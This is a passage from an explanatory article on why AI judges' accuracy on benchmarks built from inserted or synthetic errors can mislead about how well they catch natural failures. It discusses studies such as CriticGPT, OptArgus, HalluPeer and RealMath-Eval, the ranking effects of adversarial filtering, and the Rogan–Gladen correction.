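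McAleese and colleagues give two explanations. CriticGPT had become more cautious, so more of its claims were true but it caught fewer problems. It had also received less training than the production version of ChatGPT. One comparison supports the second explanation. On the detected bugs, CriticGPT without search found more problems and made fewer false claims than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training.

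An appendix to the paper adds another cause, which is that CriticGPT was trained largely on bugs that contractors chose to insert. The mix of error types in these bugs differed from that in ChatGPT's own bugs, and CriticGPT learned to leave out many types that were rare among the inserted ones.

The contractors' check may also have put ChatGPT at a disadvantage on the inserted set. The contractors had to fool a critic, which was ChatGPT for much of the training data and an early CriticGPT for much of the rest. If the test bugs came from the same mixture, some were included because ChatGPT tended to miss them. Filtering lowered ChatGPT's scores on LLMBar in a similar way.

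Inserted bugs were valuable for training, even if they were unrepresentative as a test. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on unmodified code, the critics did much worse on both the inserted and the detected bugs, as rated by GPT-4 instead of people. The researchers suspect the cause was disagreement among raters, who found it harder to compare two critiques when nobody had specified a bug in advance. Many unmodified answers also contain no serious bug for a critic to learn from.

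The detected bugs are also a poor sample of natural failures, since they exclude everything the raters overlooked. In another experiment, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT responses that a rater had called flawless, most of them not about code. When it reported a problem, OpenAI asked people to reread the response alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, they agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the response's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" responses without a critique, only 6% got a similarly low rating.

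Some natural failures were too hard for the critics as well. McAleese and colleagues paired correct and incorrect ChatGPT solutions to difficult programming contest problems and gave people 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. Critiques from an early GPT-4-sized critic made no significant difference to their accuracy. These failures were as natural as the detected bugs but much harder, so whether inserted bugs are "harder than natural ones" depends on which natural bugs a researcher collects.

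### Traces of the insertion

Inserted errors can also differ from natural ones because the method of insertion left a trace, as happened with Ballı's truncated Turkish answers. To look for such traces in the contractors' work, McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models struggled, and performance improved smoothly with model size, so the contractors had left no obvious trace.

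The classifier results don't rule out subtle traces, because a large model's score would be the same whether it recognised altered code by an odd variable name or by the bug itself. Somewhat reassuringly, critics still caught the inserted bug in about 54% of the cases that the largest classifier got most confidently wrong, so they were not relying on the clues that the classifier used.

A better test is to take away the information that a detector needs and see whether it still succeeds. *Fact over Fiction* (Obeysekara and Jayatilleke, 2026) did this with a detector for false translations from Sinhala into English. The false translations were correct ones that had been altered, for example by swapping a name or replacing a word with its opposite. Given the Sinhala sentence and the English translation, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.970, where guessing would give 0.5. This means that it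 would give a randomly chosen false translation a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one about 97% of the time.

A second detector, trained on the English translations without the source text, still reached 0.850. Many of the alterations were therefore detectable from the English alone, perhaps because an antonym did not fit its sentence or a phrase was clumsy. Such clues are not all artefacts, since real mistranslations can also read oddly. But without this control, readers could easily have credited the whole 0.970 to a comparison of the two languages.

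The main detector did use the Sinhala text. When Obeysekara and Jayatilleke removed it at test time, the detector's performance fell to chance. They also paired correct translations with the wrong Sinhala sentences. The detector flagged all of these pairs, but only 4.5% of the same translations when they were paired with the correct sentences.

It is still unknown how well the detector works on natural mistranslations. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke ran it on 1,485 translations from each of eight systems, and it flagged between 51 and 433 per system. Nobody has labelled these translations, so the counts may reflect errors, false alarms or both. They warn that their decision thresholds, which they tuned on data where half the translations were false, flag too many real translations.

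### Clean, injected and natural errors in optimisation problems

OptArgus, a detector from May 2026, looks for mistakes in optimisation models. An optimisation model describes a practical problem, such as planning deliveries at the lowest cost, as a set of equations with code to solve them. A language model that translates such a problem from ordinary language may turn "exactly two" into "at most two". The code will still run, and may even find the right minimum cost if the best plan uses two anyway.

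Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OptArgus*, built three test sets from the same 484 problems:

- The clean set has 484 solutions that experts had confirmed as correct.
- The injected set has 1,266 altered versions of those solutions, each with one specific error from a list that the researchers had drawn up.
- The natural set has 6,292 solutions, one from each of 13 models for every problem. Experts labelled all of them.

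Using the same problems for inserted and natural errors removes one of the usual differences between them. Li and colleagues compared two detectors, both running on the model DeepSeek-V3.2. The simpler one checks a whole solution with a single prompt. The other, OptArgus, uses four specialised prompts, for the goal, the variables, the constraints and the code, and then merges their findings into a short report.

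| Test set | Measure | Single prompt | OptArgus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Solutions with no error reported (%) | 48.3 | 85.3 |
| Injected | First finding has the right category (%) | 72.3 | 76.7 |
| Injected | First finding has the exact error type (%) | 33.9 | 40.3 |
| Natural | F1 for whether there is any error (%) | 52.1 | 61.7 |
| Natural | F1 averaged over the four categories (%) | 38.2 | 51.2 |

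The scores within a column don't show that natural errors are harder, because the two sets are scored differently. On the injected set, the scores measure whether the detector's first finding names the known error. On the natural set, F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of flags that are correct, so it is lowered by false alarms on good solutions, which the injected set does not contain.

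F1 also depends on how common errors are. A detector that catches 80% of faulty solutions and wrongly flags 14.7% of good ones (OptArgus's rate on the clean set) has an F1 of 82% if half the solutions are faulty and 71% if a quarter are, even when the errors are equally difficult. Belikova and Rykov report a larger difference in hallucination detection, where a single prediction scores anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on the unit that annotators mark and the metric that goes with it.

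The two detectors can be compared within each set because both were tested on the same cases with the same measures. OptArgus did better on all three sets, even when Li and colleagues replaced DeepSeek with Qwen3-Max-Preview, although its lead in naming the exact type of injected error was then small. The detectors therefore ranked in the same order on injected errors as on natural ones. With only two detectors, this is weak evidence that the order would hold more generally.

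OptArgus's lead looks larger on the natural set, but this too may be due to the measures used. Its greatest strength is that it rarely raises false alarms, which does little to raise its score on a set where every solution is faulty.

The two sets also differ in their mix of errors. The natural solutions include 1,126 with a mistake in the variables but only 92 with a mistake in the goal, whereas the injected set covers as many specific types of error as the researchers could reasonably construct. The injected set is therefore more useful for finding which rare errors a detector misses, and the natural set is more useful for estimating how well the detector would do on solutions from these 13 models.

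A direct comparison would need only one more calculation from the same data. Li and colleagues could report the share of faulty solutions in which each detector found any error, for both the injected and the natural set. Repeating this within each category would keep the mix of errors from affecting the result.

### Detectors trained on inserted errors

Before language models became common judges, researchers had already noticed that success on synthetic errors could be misleading. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (Goyal and Durrett, 2021) studied small classifiers that check whether a news summary agrees with its article. Such classifiers need thousands of labelled examples, so researchers had begun to produce false summaries automatically.

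Goyal and Durrett tried two methods of producing flawed summaries. In the first, a script altered a correct summary by swapping a name, number or pronoun, adding a "not", or introducing noise such as a repeated word. In the second, a model paraphrased the summary, and they used its tenth-best version, which was more likely than its best to contain a factual error.

The classifiers were over 90% accurate on new examples made by the same method. Goyal and Durrett then tested them on real summaries from two sources. CNN/Daily Mail summaries stay close to the article's wording, while XSum summaries condense the article into one heavily reworded sentence. The table gives accuracy averaged over correct and false summaries, so guessing would score 50%. The ranges cover different classifier designs.

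| Training examples | Real CNN/Daily Mail summaries (%) | Real XSum summaries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Altered by a script | 72.3–76.7 | 50.9–53.6 |
| Tenth-best paraphrases | 64.4–72.1 | 51.6–54.2 |
| 2,000 real XSum summaries, labelled by people | 55.9 at best | 65.6–78.7 |

The classifiers trained on synthetic errors lost some accuracy on CNN/Daily Mail and nearly all of it on XSum. Goyal and Durrett attribute this to differences between the kinds of synthetic and real errors. The script mostly changed names and other noun phrases. Real errors in CNN/Daily Mail summaries usually arose when a system shortened or merged sentences. One summary, for example, stated that two boys were in critical condition at the U.S. Virgin Islands, but they were in a hospital after a trip there. On XSum, 60% of the errors by a leading summarisation system introduced information not in the article.

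Training examples wrongly labeled "correct" may also have contributed to the failure. The script-based method treats a dataset's reference summaries as correct, but Goyal and Durrett cite an earlier finding that about 75% of XSum's reference summaries are not fully supported by their articles. The XSum classifiers were therefore trained on many unsupported statements labeled "correct", which would have taught them to accept the kind of error that XSum systems make. The experiment does not show how much of the failure came from these labels and how much from unrealistic errors.

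The last row of the table shows that training on synthetic errors from the same source as the test data can work better than training on natural errors from a different source. Classifiers trained on 2,000 real XSum summaries did well on XSum but reached only 55.9% on CNN/Daily Mail, about 21 points below the best classifier trained on synthetic errors for CNN/Daily Mail.

In September 2026, *HalluPeer* reported a more encouraging result from a similar test with a language model, on false statements in reviews of scientific papers. It used a model to insert errors into human-written reviews from two machine learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and fine-tuned several models to detect them. It also annotated 1,161 unaltered NeurIPS reviews by hand and found 20 genuine errors by reviewers. Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned only on inserted errors in ICLR reviews, detected all 20.

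Twenty errors is a small sample, and even a detector that caught only 83% of such errors would have about a 2.5% chance of catching all 20. The false alarms are a bigger problem, because the model also flagged 22.1% of the reviews without an error. If each genuine error was in a separate review, there were about 252 false alarms, and only about 7% of the flagged reviews contained a genuine error.

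The false alarm rate seems to have been much lower on reviews with injected errors. The published precision and accuracy imply a rate of roughly 4%, although that is for a version of the model trained on NeurIPS reviews rather than ICLR ones. If the two versions are comparable, training on injected errors prepared the model well for real errors but poorly for ordinary good reviews.

The selection of good reviews could explain this. *HalluPeer* used only reviews that agreed with the meta-review, an overall assessment that draws on all the reviews of a paper. This was meant to exclude reviews that already contained mistakes, but it also excluded unusual and dissenting reviews, which a detector will encounter in practice. *HalluPeer* also reports another source of false alarms, found by inspecting flagged reviews. Some reviewers had repeated an exaggerated claim from the paper under review,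 and the detector treated it as the reviewer's mistake.

This success came from a fine-tuned model, and judges that were only prompted did much worse. GPT-5.2 caught 89% of the NeurIPS reviews with injected errors, but its overall accuracy of 58% implies that it also flagged about 73% of the unaltered ones. The prompted models also had lower detection rates than the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on genuine errors.

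### The right mistake in the wrong place

Making inserted errors more realistic may not be enough to fix poor transfer to natural ones. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried to teach models to notice and repair their own mistakes while solving a problem. They found poor transfer even when the injected errors were very similar to the model's own. Their study was about training rather than judging.

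The experiments used three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on four-digit multiplications and 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the training solutions contained one to four injected errors. Each injection replaced a correct step with a wrong one, an announcement that the model had made a mistake, and then the correct step. In one multiplication, the solution first adds 9,872 and 86,380 to get 106,252, then announces the mistake and gives the correct sum, 96,252. The training rewarded the announcement and the correction but not the wrong step.

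Wu and colleagues designed the errors after studying the mistakes that models made in multiplication, such as failing to carry a digit. To check whether the designed errors matched natural ones, they took 100 solutions with a natural mistake from each model and had their program generate 10,000 errors for the step where the mistake occurred. In 95.3% to 99.0% of cases, depending on the model, at least one generated error was identical to the natural mistake.

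After training, the models recognised injected errors well but were much worse at recognising natural ones. The natural errors came from a second version of each model, trained only on correct solutions.

| Model and task | Response to the error | Injected errors (%) | Natural errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, multiplication | Recognised | 83 | 20 |
| Qwen, multiplication | Recognised | 100 | 78 |
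| Qwen, multiplication | Corrected | 99 | 40 |
| Qwen, Sudoku | Recognised | 94 | 8 |

The training raised the models' accuracy by less than five percentage points on multiplication, and by about ten points on Sudoku for two of the three models. The Sudoku row has the largest gap, but it is weaker evidence than the multiplication rows because Wu and colleagues reported the match between injected and natural errors only for multiplication.

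Wu and colleagues conclude that natural mistakes depend on their context in a way that the injected ones did not. The check on the match helps to explain this difference by showing that the program could reproduce the model's mistake at the step where it occurred. In training, however, the program chose steps at random, so many errors fell at steps that the model could do reliably, where a wrong result would conflict with the model's own calculation. At a step that the model finds difficult, it may calculate the same wrong result again and leave it uncorrected. In a quarter of the cases where Qwen failed to correct a natural mistake in multiplication, it repeated the mistake exactly.

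Judges could have the same problem when they share the weaknesses of the model they grade. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, did much worse on JudgeBench pairs made from its own answers than on pairs made from GPT-4o's. A stronger judge, or one with different weaknesses, might detect the natural mistakes at least as easily as the injected ones. Wu and colleagues did not test judges, so this is a conjecture. If it is right, people who create corrupted responses need to consider where models go wrong as well as how, for instance by inserting errors at steps where a model's repeated attempts disagree.

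### Whose mistakes are natural

The natural errors in *HalluPeer* came from human reviewers, and those in *OptArgus* came from language models. Both are natural, meaning nobody planned them, but they are not interchangeable. *RealMath-Eval*, a benchmark from June 2026, shows how much the writer can matter.

Its makers collected 224 high school students' answers to 14 mathematics exam questions, then had seven models, most of them small, write another 224 answers to the same questions as a student would. Experts scored both sets by the same process. Four AI judges were each given the question, a reference solution with a marking scheme, and the answer to score. The table shows how often each judge's score differed from the expert's by at least two points, which the makers count as a failure.

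| Judge | Student answers (%) | Model-written answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 26.3 | 17.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.7 | 12.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.1 | 26.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.7 | 43.4 |

Every judge failed more often on student answers than on model-written ones. Gemini 3 Pro had the largest gap, failing on 28.7% of student answers and 12.8% of model-written ones. DeepSeek-V3.2's gap of about five points could be chance in a sample this size. Qwen was the most reliable judge of student answers and Gemini of model-written ones, although they differed by only about five cases on the student answers.

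The exam answers could be scored fairly consistently. When a second person marked 50 of the students' answers, the scores matched the first expert's exactly in 82% of cases and never differed by two or more points. The students' answers and the model-written answers also had a similar spread of quality. Low scores were slightly more common among the model-written answers (30% against 26%), and high scores were slightly less common (25% against 30%).

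The judges often identified the mistake but deducted too little for it. One student replaced 2 sin *x* cos *x* with 2 sin 2*x* instead of sin 2*x* and did the rest of the question with the wrong function. Gemini pointed out the error but gave 11 points out of 14 because the later steps followed logically from it, while the expert gave 2. In another case, Gemini gave full marks to an answer that left out much of the required working, on the grounds that the student must have done it.

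These are disagreements about how strictly to mark, so a judge that can find the error may still get the score wrong. They may be rarer with model-written answers because models tend to write out every step. The researchers favour a different explanation, that students make more varied and less predictable mistakes. In their analysis, the models' errors clustered more tightly, and the next step in a faulty solution was harder for language models to predict when a student had written it. This explanation fits the results, but the analysis does not show that unpredictability caused the wrong scores.

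Untidy presentation seems to explain few of the judge's scoring errors. The researchers took 72 answers that a judge had scored inaccurately and rewrote them in a standard format without changing the reasoning, but 88.9% still got a score at least two points off. Some of the improvement in the rest may be due to chance, since all 72 were chosen because their first scores were inaccurate. Different instructions did not help Gemini either. Its failure rate on student answers rose from 28.7% to between 31.2% and 34.8% under three alternative methods, which included a separate checking step and a vote among several judgments.

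One difference remains, because the students wrote by hand and software transcribed their answers. The researchers checked the transcriptions against the originals and removed doubtful cases, but they may have missed small errors. With only 14 questions, the size of the gap could be quite different on another exam.

Which of the two sets is natural depends on whose work the judge will grade. If a school wants a judge to mark homework, students' mistakes are natural, and answers from a model posing as a student are a substitute. For a developer who wants to check a model's mathematics, the model's own mistakes are natural, and a judge's difficulty grading students' exam papers may not matter.

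Even then, not every model's mistakes are a suitable test of a judge. The seven models in *RealMath-Eval* were acting as students, and several have 7 or 8 billion parameters. A judge that scores their work accurately might still miss the mistakes of a much stronger model answering in its usual style.

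## How the choice of failure cases biases measured accuracy

Judges detect some kinds of error more reliably than others, so a judge's measured detection rate depends partly on how many of each kind a benchmark contains. Suppose each failure case has one type of error. If $w_t$ is the share of cases with error type *t*, and $d_t$ is the share of those cases that the judge detects, its overall detection rate is

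$$D=\sum_t w_t\,d_t .$$

The rates $d_t$ can differ widely. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, reviewed conversations in which an AI agent took food and drink orders. The agent's built-in judge caught some errors visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic or an answer in the wrong language. It rarely caught errors that spanned several turns, such as placing an order that the customer had not clearly confirmed. Part of the problem was that the scoring scheme had no category for faulty carts or confirmations. The judge wrote 114 notes about these faults but scored 113 of them under "brand voice", and the automatic check that could fail a conversation did not use brand voice scores.

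*Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) found that judges detected most of the false findings a model had inserted into radiology reports, but undercounted missing findings when a report lacked more than one.

### How two judges can trade places

The numbers in this example are invented. Two judges are tested on three types of error, which occur in different proportions in the synthetic benchmark than among the natural failures.

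| Error type | Judge A detects (%) | Judge B detects (%) | Share of synthetic cases (%) | Share of natural failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic answer | 99 | 90 | 60 | 5 |
| Factual error | 80 | 75 | 30 | 35 |
| Reasoning error | 45 | 65 | 10 | 60 |

On the synthetic mix, judge A detects 0.60 × 99 + 0.30 × 80 + 0.10 × 45 = 87.9% of the failures, and judge B detects 83.0%. On the natural mix, A detects 60.0% and B detects 69.8%. A developer who chose A for its benchmark score would have picked the judge that detects fewer natural failures.

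A scores higher than B on any mix with less than 20% reasoning errors, and B scores higher on any mix with more than about 31%, whatever the proportions of the other cases.

The ranking of real judges also changes between benchmarks. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and the first RewardBench. They measured agreement with the gold labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 went from 17th to fifth.

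The two judges scored 0.465 and 0.430 on MT-Bench, but 0.283 and 0.715 on JudgeBench. All 21 judges scored between 0.376 and 0.511 on MT-Bench, so a small difference there could move a judge many places. MT-Bench also records people's preferences, whereas JudgeBench has checkable answers, so the mix of errors can't account for the whole change. A strong judge may do well whatever the mix, since Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first or second on all three benchmarks.

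### What reweighting can repair

A synthetic benchmark can misstate a judge's natural detection rate because it has the wrong mix of error types, or because its cases are easier or harder than natural errors of the same type. With *S* for synthetic and *N* for natural, the difference between the two rates is

$$D^N-D^S=\sum_t (w_t^N-w_t^S)\,d_t^S+\sum_t w_t^N\,(d_t^N-d_t^S).$$

The first sum is the effect of the mix, and the second is the effect of difficulty within each type.

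A researcher who knows the natural shares can remove the first effect by measuring the judge's accuracy on each type of synthetic error and weighting the results by those shares. In the invented example, this gives exactly 60.0% for A and 69.8% for B, because the example assumes that each judge detects a given type of error at the same rate in both sets.

Reweighting makes the score less precise when an error type that is common in natural failures is rare in the benchmark. If the synthetic set had 200 cases, only 20 would be reasoning errors, but they would carry 60% of the weight. The standard error of A's reweighted score would be about 7 percentage points, which is large compared with the 10-point gap between the judges. If the benchmark had no reasoning errors, reweighting could not correct for their absence.

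The mix of errors in a benchmark can be wrong even when every case looks realistic. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that annotators mistook 164 of 196 faulty model-written programs for human work and rated the models' errors as more plausible than the students'. But the models mostly made textbook mistakes. 46.4% of their errors were faulty conditions and 21.9% were boundary errors. The students' mistakes were more varied, and 28.3% of their programs fell into a category for everything else.

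Reweighting can't remove the second effect. If judge A detects 45% of the synthetic reasoning errors but only 30% of the natural ones, its reweighted score is still 60%, while its true detection rate on natural failures is 51%.

The self-correction experiments of Wu and colleagues suggest that such differences can be large. Their program covered the models' natural mistakes, and in 70% of the Qwen solutions they checked, the program gave Qwen's exact mistake a probability above 15% at the step where it occurred. Qwen still corrected far fewer of its natural mistakes than of the injected ones.

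Defining failure types more finely can turn some differences in difficulty into differences in the mix of types, which a researcher can adjust for by reweighting. For example, errors at easy steps and errors at hard steps could count as separate types. This requires synthetic examples of both and a way to recognise each in natural failures.

### Artefacts that reveal or hide an error

Construction artefacts change how hard the synthetic cases are, so reweighting doesn't remove their effect either. The artefacts can raise a judge's score by making the bad response easier to identify, or lower it by making the bad response more attractive.

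*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested how well a baseline could detect hallucinations in six datasets by comparing an answer's words with those of the reference answer, without checking any facts. The baseline reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, where a model was instructed to write the false answers, and between 0.69 and 0.89 on three other datasets that supply both a correct and a false answer. On two datasets of freely generated responses, it scored about 0.50, no better than guessing.

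The baseline needs the reference answer, so a judge without one could not get 0.98 from wording alone. Most of the detectors in the study also read a model's internal activations, which judges don't do. But in the four datasets with high baseline scores, the detector's input contains both answers, much as a judge's input does in a pairwise benchmark, so a high score there could come from differences in wording. Two trained detectors reached about 0.91 on one of the harder, freely generated datasets, but on the other, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

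A clue that helps a judge spot synthetic failures is an artefact only if natural failures lack it. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that response length alone could match or beat more elaborate hallucination detectors. False responses tended to be longer both in HaluEval and in models' ordinary outputs, so equalising response lengths in a benchmark might remove a clue that works in real use. However, an AI judge labelled the ordinary outputs, so some of the pattern there could reflect that judge's tendency to label long answers false.

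Artefacts can also hide an error. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure this in *Justice or Prejudice?*. They have a model change one feature of an answer, such as its length, its tone or the presence of an invented citation, but not its correctness, and count how often the judge's verdict stays the same. As a control, they also count how often the judge repeats its verdict when nothing has changed.

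In one example, two answers correctly calculate that a dot product is 11, and the weaker answer then gains a made-up textbook reference. A judge that switches to preferring the weaker answer is responding to the citation. If a model adds such a citation while inserting an error into a response, the same judge may miss the error, even though it would have caught it without the citation.

Length may mislead recent judges less than it did earlier ones. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in the two answers' lengths and the verdict for all 21 judges. However, they used only one pairwise prompt and measured this only on MT-Bench.

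Some artefacts are faults rather than stylistic differences, such as the output limit that produced Ballı's false 32-point drop. Others are too subtle to see, so OpenAI trained classifiers to detect traces of tampering in CriticGPT's test code.

### Filtering changes the ranking

Adversarial filtering makes a benchmark harder, but by different amounts for different judges. Suppose the maker of the invented benchmark starts with 1,000 synthetic cases and keeps only those that judge A misses. This leaves 6 off-topic answers, 60 factual errors and 55 reasoning errors. Judge A now scores 0%. If judge B's mistakes within each failure type are unrelated to A's, B scores 71.2%, even though A scored higher before the filtering.

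A judge that makes the same mistakes as A would also score close to 0%. This is most likely for a judge built on the same model, but it can happen with others. For example, LLMBar's filter used ChatGPT, but PaLM 2 also did much worse on the filtered pairs. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and a separate kind of judge from other vendors.

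In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this with 18 older language models on classification and multiple-choice questions rather than judging. They filtered the examples by repeatedly training simple classifiers on one model's internal representations of them and removing the examples the classifiers got right.

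On one dataset, where models decide whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. The scores were then so close together that a few examples could change the ranking, which also varied with the choice of filter. When the filter used the same pretrained model as the model under test, all but the weakest models fell several places in the ranking, and none rose.

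Filtering also raises the share of wrong gold labels, because a judge that is right about a mislabelled case appears to get it wrong, so the filter keeps the case. If 20 of 1,000 cases are mislabelled and the filter judge reaches the true verdict 90% of the time, the filter keeps 98 correctly labelled cases and 18 mislabelled ones. The share of wrong labels rises from 2% to almost 16%, and even a perfect judge would score only about 84%.

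Phang and colleagues found that stronger filters kept examples on which human annotators agreed less. Some of these examples may have had wrong labels, while others may have been ambiguous or difficult.

### When the judge and the writer are related

A judge may favour the style of a model from its own family. If such a model writes the errors, this matters most when that model produces only the bad response in a pair, because the judge is then biased towards the wrong answer. JudgeBench avoids this problem by taking both responses from the same model. In single-answer grading, the bias lowers the detection rate, and it also lowers the false alarm rate if the model that wrote the errors wrote the good responses too.

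The size of the effect varies between studies. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites studies in which judges favoured related models by 3 to 12 percentage points. One of them crossed four families of open-weight models, with no judge scoring its own output, and found a preference of 3.4 to 8.4 points. The paper's own analysis detected no such preference, but its data covered only one pair of vendors and could not rule out an effect of that size. Even a 5-point advantage would erase judge A's lead over judge B on the synthetic mix.

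The direction of the bias can also change with the task. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a ratio that is above 1 when a judge gives more undeserved credit to related models than to others. Llama Maverick had a ratio of 1.20 on programming tasks but 0.72 on medical ones. Most judges favoured related models, and GPT-5 had by far the highest ratio, 11.91, on the programming tasks.

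Judges' preference for responses from their own model family doesn't always change how models rank. In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, judges from the Claude, Gemini and GPT families were slightly less likely to call their own family's responses unacceptable, but correcting for this leniency left the tested models in broadly the same order.

A judge may also find errors easier to recognise when a model from its own family wrote them, which would raise its score. That could be one reason why GPT-5.5 ranked higher on the RankJudge conversations it had written itself. But GPT-4.1 had no clear advantage in finding the errors it had inserted into the radiology reports. The net effect of using a judge and a writer from the same family is therefore hard to predict, and a benchmark written by a single model can't separate that effect from the judge's ability.

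### Benchmarks without good responses

A benchmark that contains only failures rewards a judge that flags everything. It also flatters less extreme judges, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro in the Singapore study of programming feedback. In this invented comparison, judge C is stricter than judge D:

| | Judge C | Judge D |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (%) | 85 | 75 |
| False alarm rate (%) | 30 | 5 |
| Detection rate minus false alarm rate (points) | 55 | 70 |
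| Accuracy when 20% of responses are bad (%) | 73 | 91 |

D is clearly better than C for most purposes when we also count good responses, although C scores 10 points higher on failures alone. Ghafouri's main measure for clinical judges is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, which statisticians call *Youden's J*.

False alarms, in which a judge rejects a correct answer, make up a good share of real judges' mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, 60% to 65% of the errors by the three best judges were acceptances of wrong answers. The other 35% to 40% were false alarms, often because a solution to a competition problem used unusual notation or an uncommon method. A benchmark without correct solutions would have missed all of these false alarms.

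A benchmark with too many errors per response can mislead in a similar way. On the radiology reports, most combinations of judge and prompt counted too many errors when experts had found fewer than six, and too few when experts had found more than six. Someone who tested these judges only on heavily corrupted reports would conclude that they were too lenient, and would not see that they overcount errors in reports with few.

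Every pair in a pairwise benchmark includes a better response, so a judge can't score well by rejecting everything. But choosing the better of two responses doesn't show how good a response must be for the judge to accept it. A judge could choose correctly in every pair and still reject most good responses when it grades them one at a time.

### How a wrong detection rate distorts a failure rate

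Developers often use a judge to estimate how often a model fails. If θ is the true failure rate, *d* the judge's detection rate and *f* its false alarm rate, the judge flags a share

$$q=\theta d+(1-\theta)f$$

of the responses. Solving for θ gives

$$\theta=\frac{q-f}{d-f}.$$

This is the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues recommend it for AI judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a compact derivation. Both write it for the share of good responses instead, which is equivalent.

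Suppose a model fails 20% of the time, and the judge detects 60% of these natural failures and wrongly flags 5% of the good responses. It flags 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 16% of all responses. With the correct rates, the estimated failure rate is (0.16 − 0.05)/(0.60 − 0.05) = 20%, which matches the true rate. If the developer instead uses a detection rate of 95% from a synthetic benchmark, the estimate is (0.16 − 0.05)/(0.95 − 0.05), or about 12%.

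The correction made the estimate worse, since the uncorrected 16% was closer to the true rate of 20%. Under the formula's assumption that the judge misses almost nothing, a low number of flags means that the model is good.

With these rates, the estimate is always about 61% of the true value (0.55/0.90), so it would still show whether failures had doubled or halved, as long as the judge's real error rates stayed the same. Those rates could change if a new version of the model made different kinds of mistakes. For example, if it made fewer factual errors and more reasoning errors, a judge like A would miss more of its errors, and the model could appear to improve when it hadn't.

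### Which differences the correction tolerates

Lee and colleagues state that the formula assumes the judge is as likely to flag a good response in the test data as in the *calibration set*, the labelled responses used to measure the judge's error rates. The same must hold for bad responses, but their share may differ between the two sets.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested this tolerance by varying the share of good responses in the calibration set from 30% to 70%, while the share in the test data stayed near 51%. The average bias of the Rogan–Gladen estimate remained below 0.7 percentage points. The paper's own method, which is more precise when the two sets match, was off by up to 14 points. A calibration set can therefore contain far more failures than real traffic, as long as they are, on average, as easy to detect as real ones. Synthetic failures make it easy to raise the share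 of failures, but they may be easier or harder to detect than real ones.

Even with natural failures, a judge's error rates may differ from one model to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, with Mistral Large as the judge. The judge had a Youden's J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49).

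The correction divides by *J*, so a weak judge magnifies any mistake in the borrowed rates. Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident wrong answer but left an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. The most reliable method in the study starts from the human labels on each model's own answers and uses the judge only to refine the estimate, giving the judge less weight when it is poor. This method correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the lead at 14.9 points.

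Natural failures may be scarce, which makes it hard to measure the rates on the model's own outputs. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether the films and products that models recommended were in the catalogue. In one film catalogue's data, people had labelled only three items as missing, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. The formula also gives no useful answer if the judge flags nothing. Zhang and colleagues had this problem with the ordering agent, whose automatic check passed all 100 conversations in a batch where reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

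### Bounding the judge's error

When natural failures are scarce, a researcher can use a range for each of the judge's error rates instead of a single figure. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, do this with a small set of human-labelled responses and a much larger set that only the judge has labelled, both from the model under test. They look for the failure rate, detection rate and false alarm rate that best fit all the labels together, while keeping the two judge rates within limits.

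The limits come from the human-labelled responses. Shen and colleagues start by treating every possible rate as equally likely, update this with the observed counts, and keep the middle 75% of the resulting distribution. The range narrows with more labels.

A simplified calculation with the earlier numbers shows the benefit. Suppose people have labelled 30 natural failures and the judge caught 18 of them. The 75% range for its detection rate is then about 50% to 69%. If the judge flags 16% of responses and its false alarm rate is known to be 5%, that range puts the failure rate between about 17% and 25%. At a true failure rate of 20%, people would have to label about 150 responses to find those 30 failures.

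If the judge caught 950 of 1,000 synthetic failures, the range would be much narrower, from 12.1% to 12.3%, but it would be wrong. More cases reduce the random error but not the difference between synthetic and natural failures. Shen and colleagues also show that limits that exclude the judge's real error rates bias the result. They accept some risk of bias because tighter limits make the estimate less variable.

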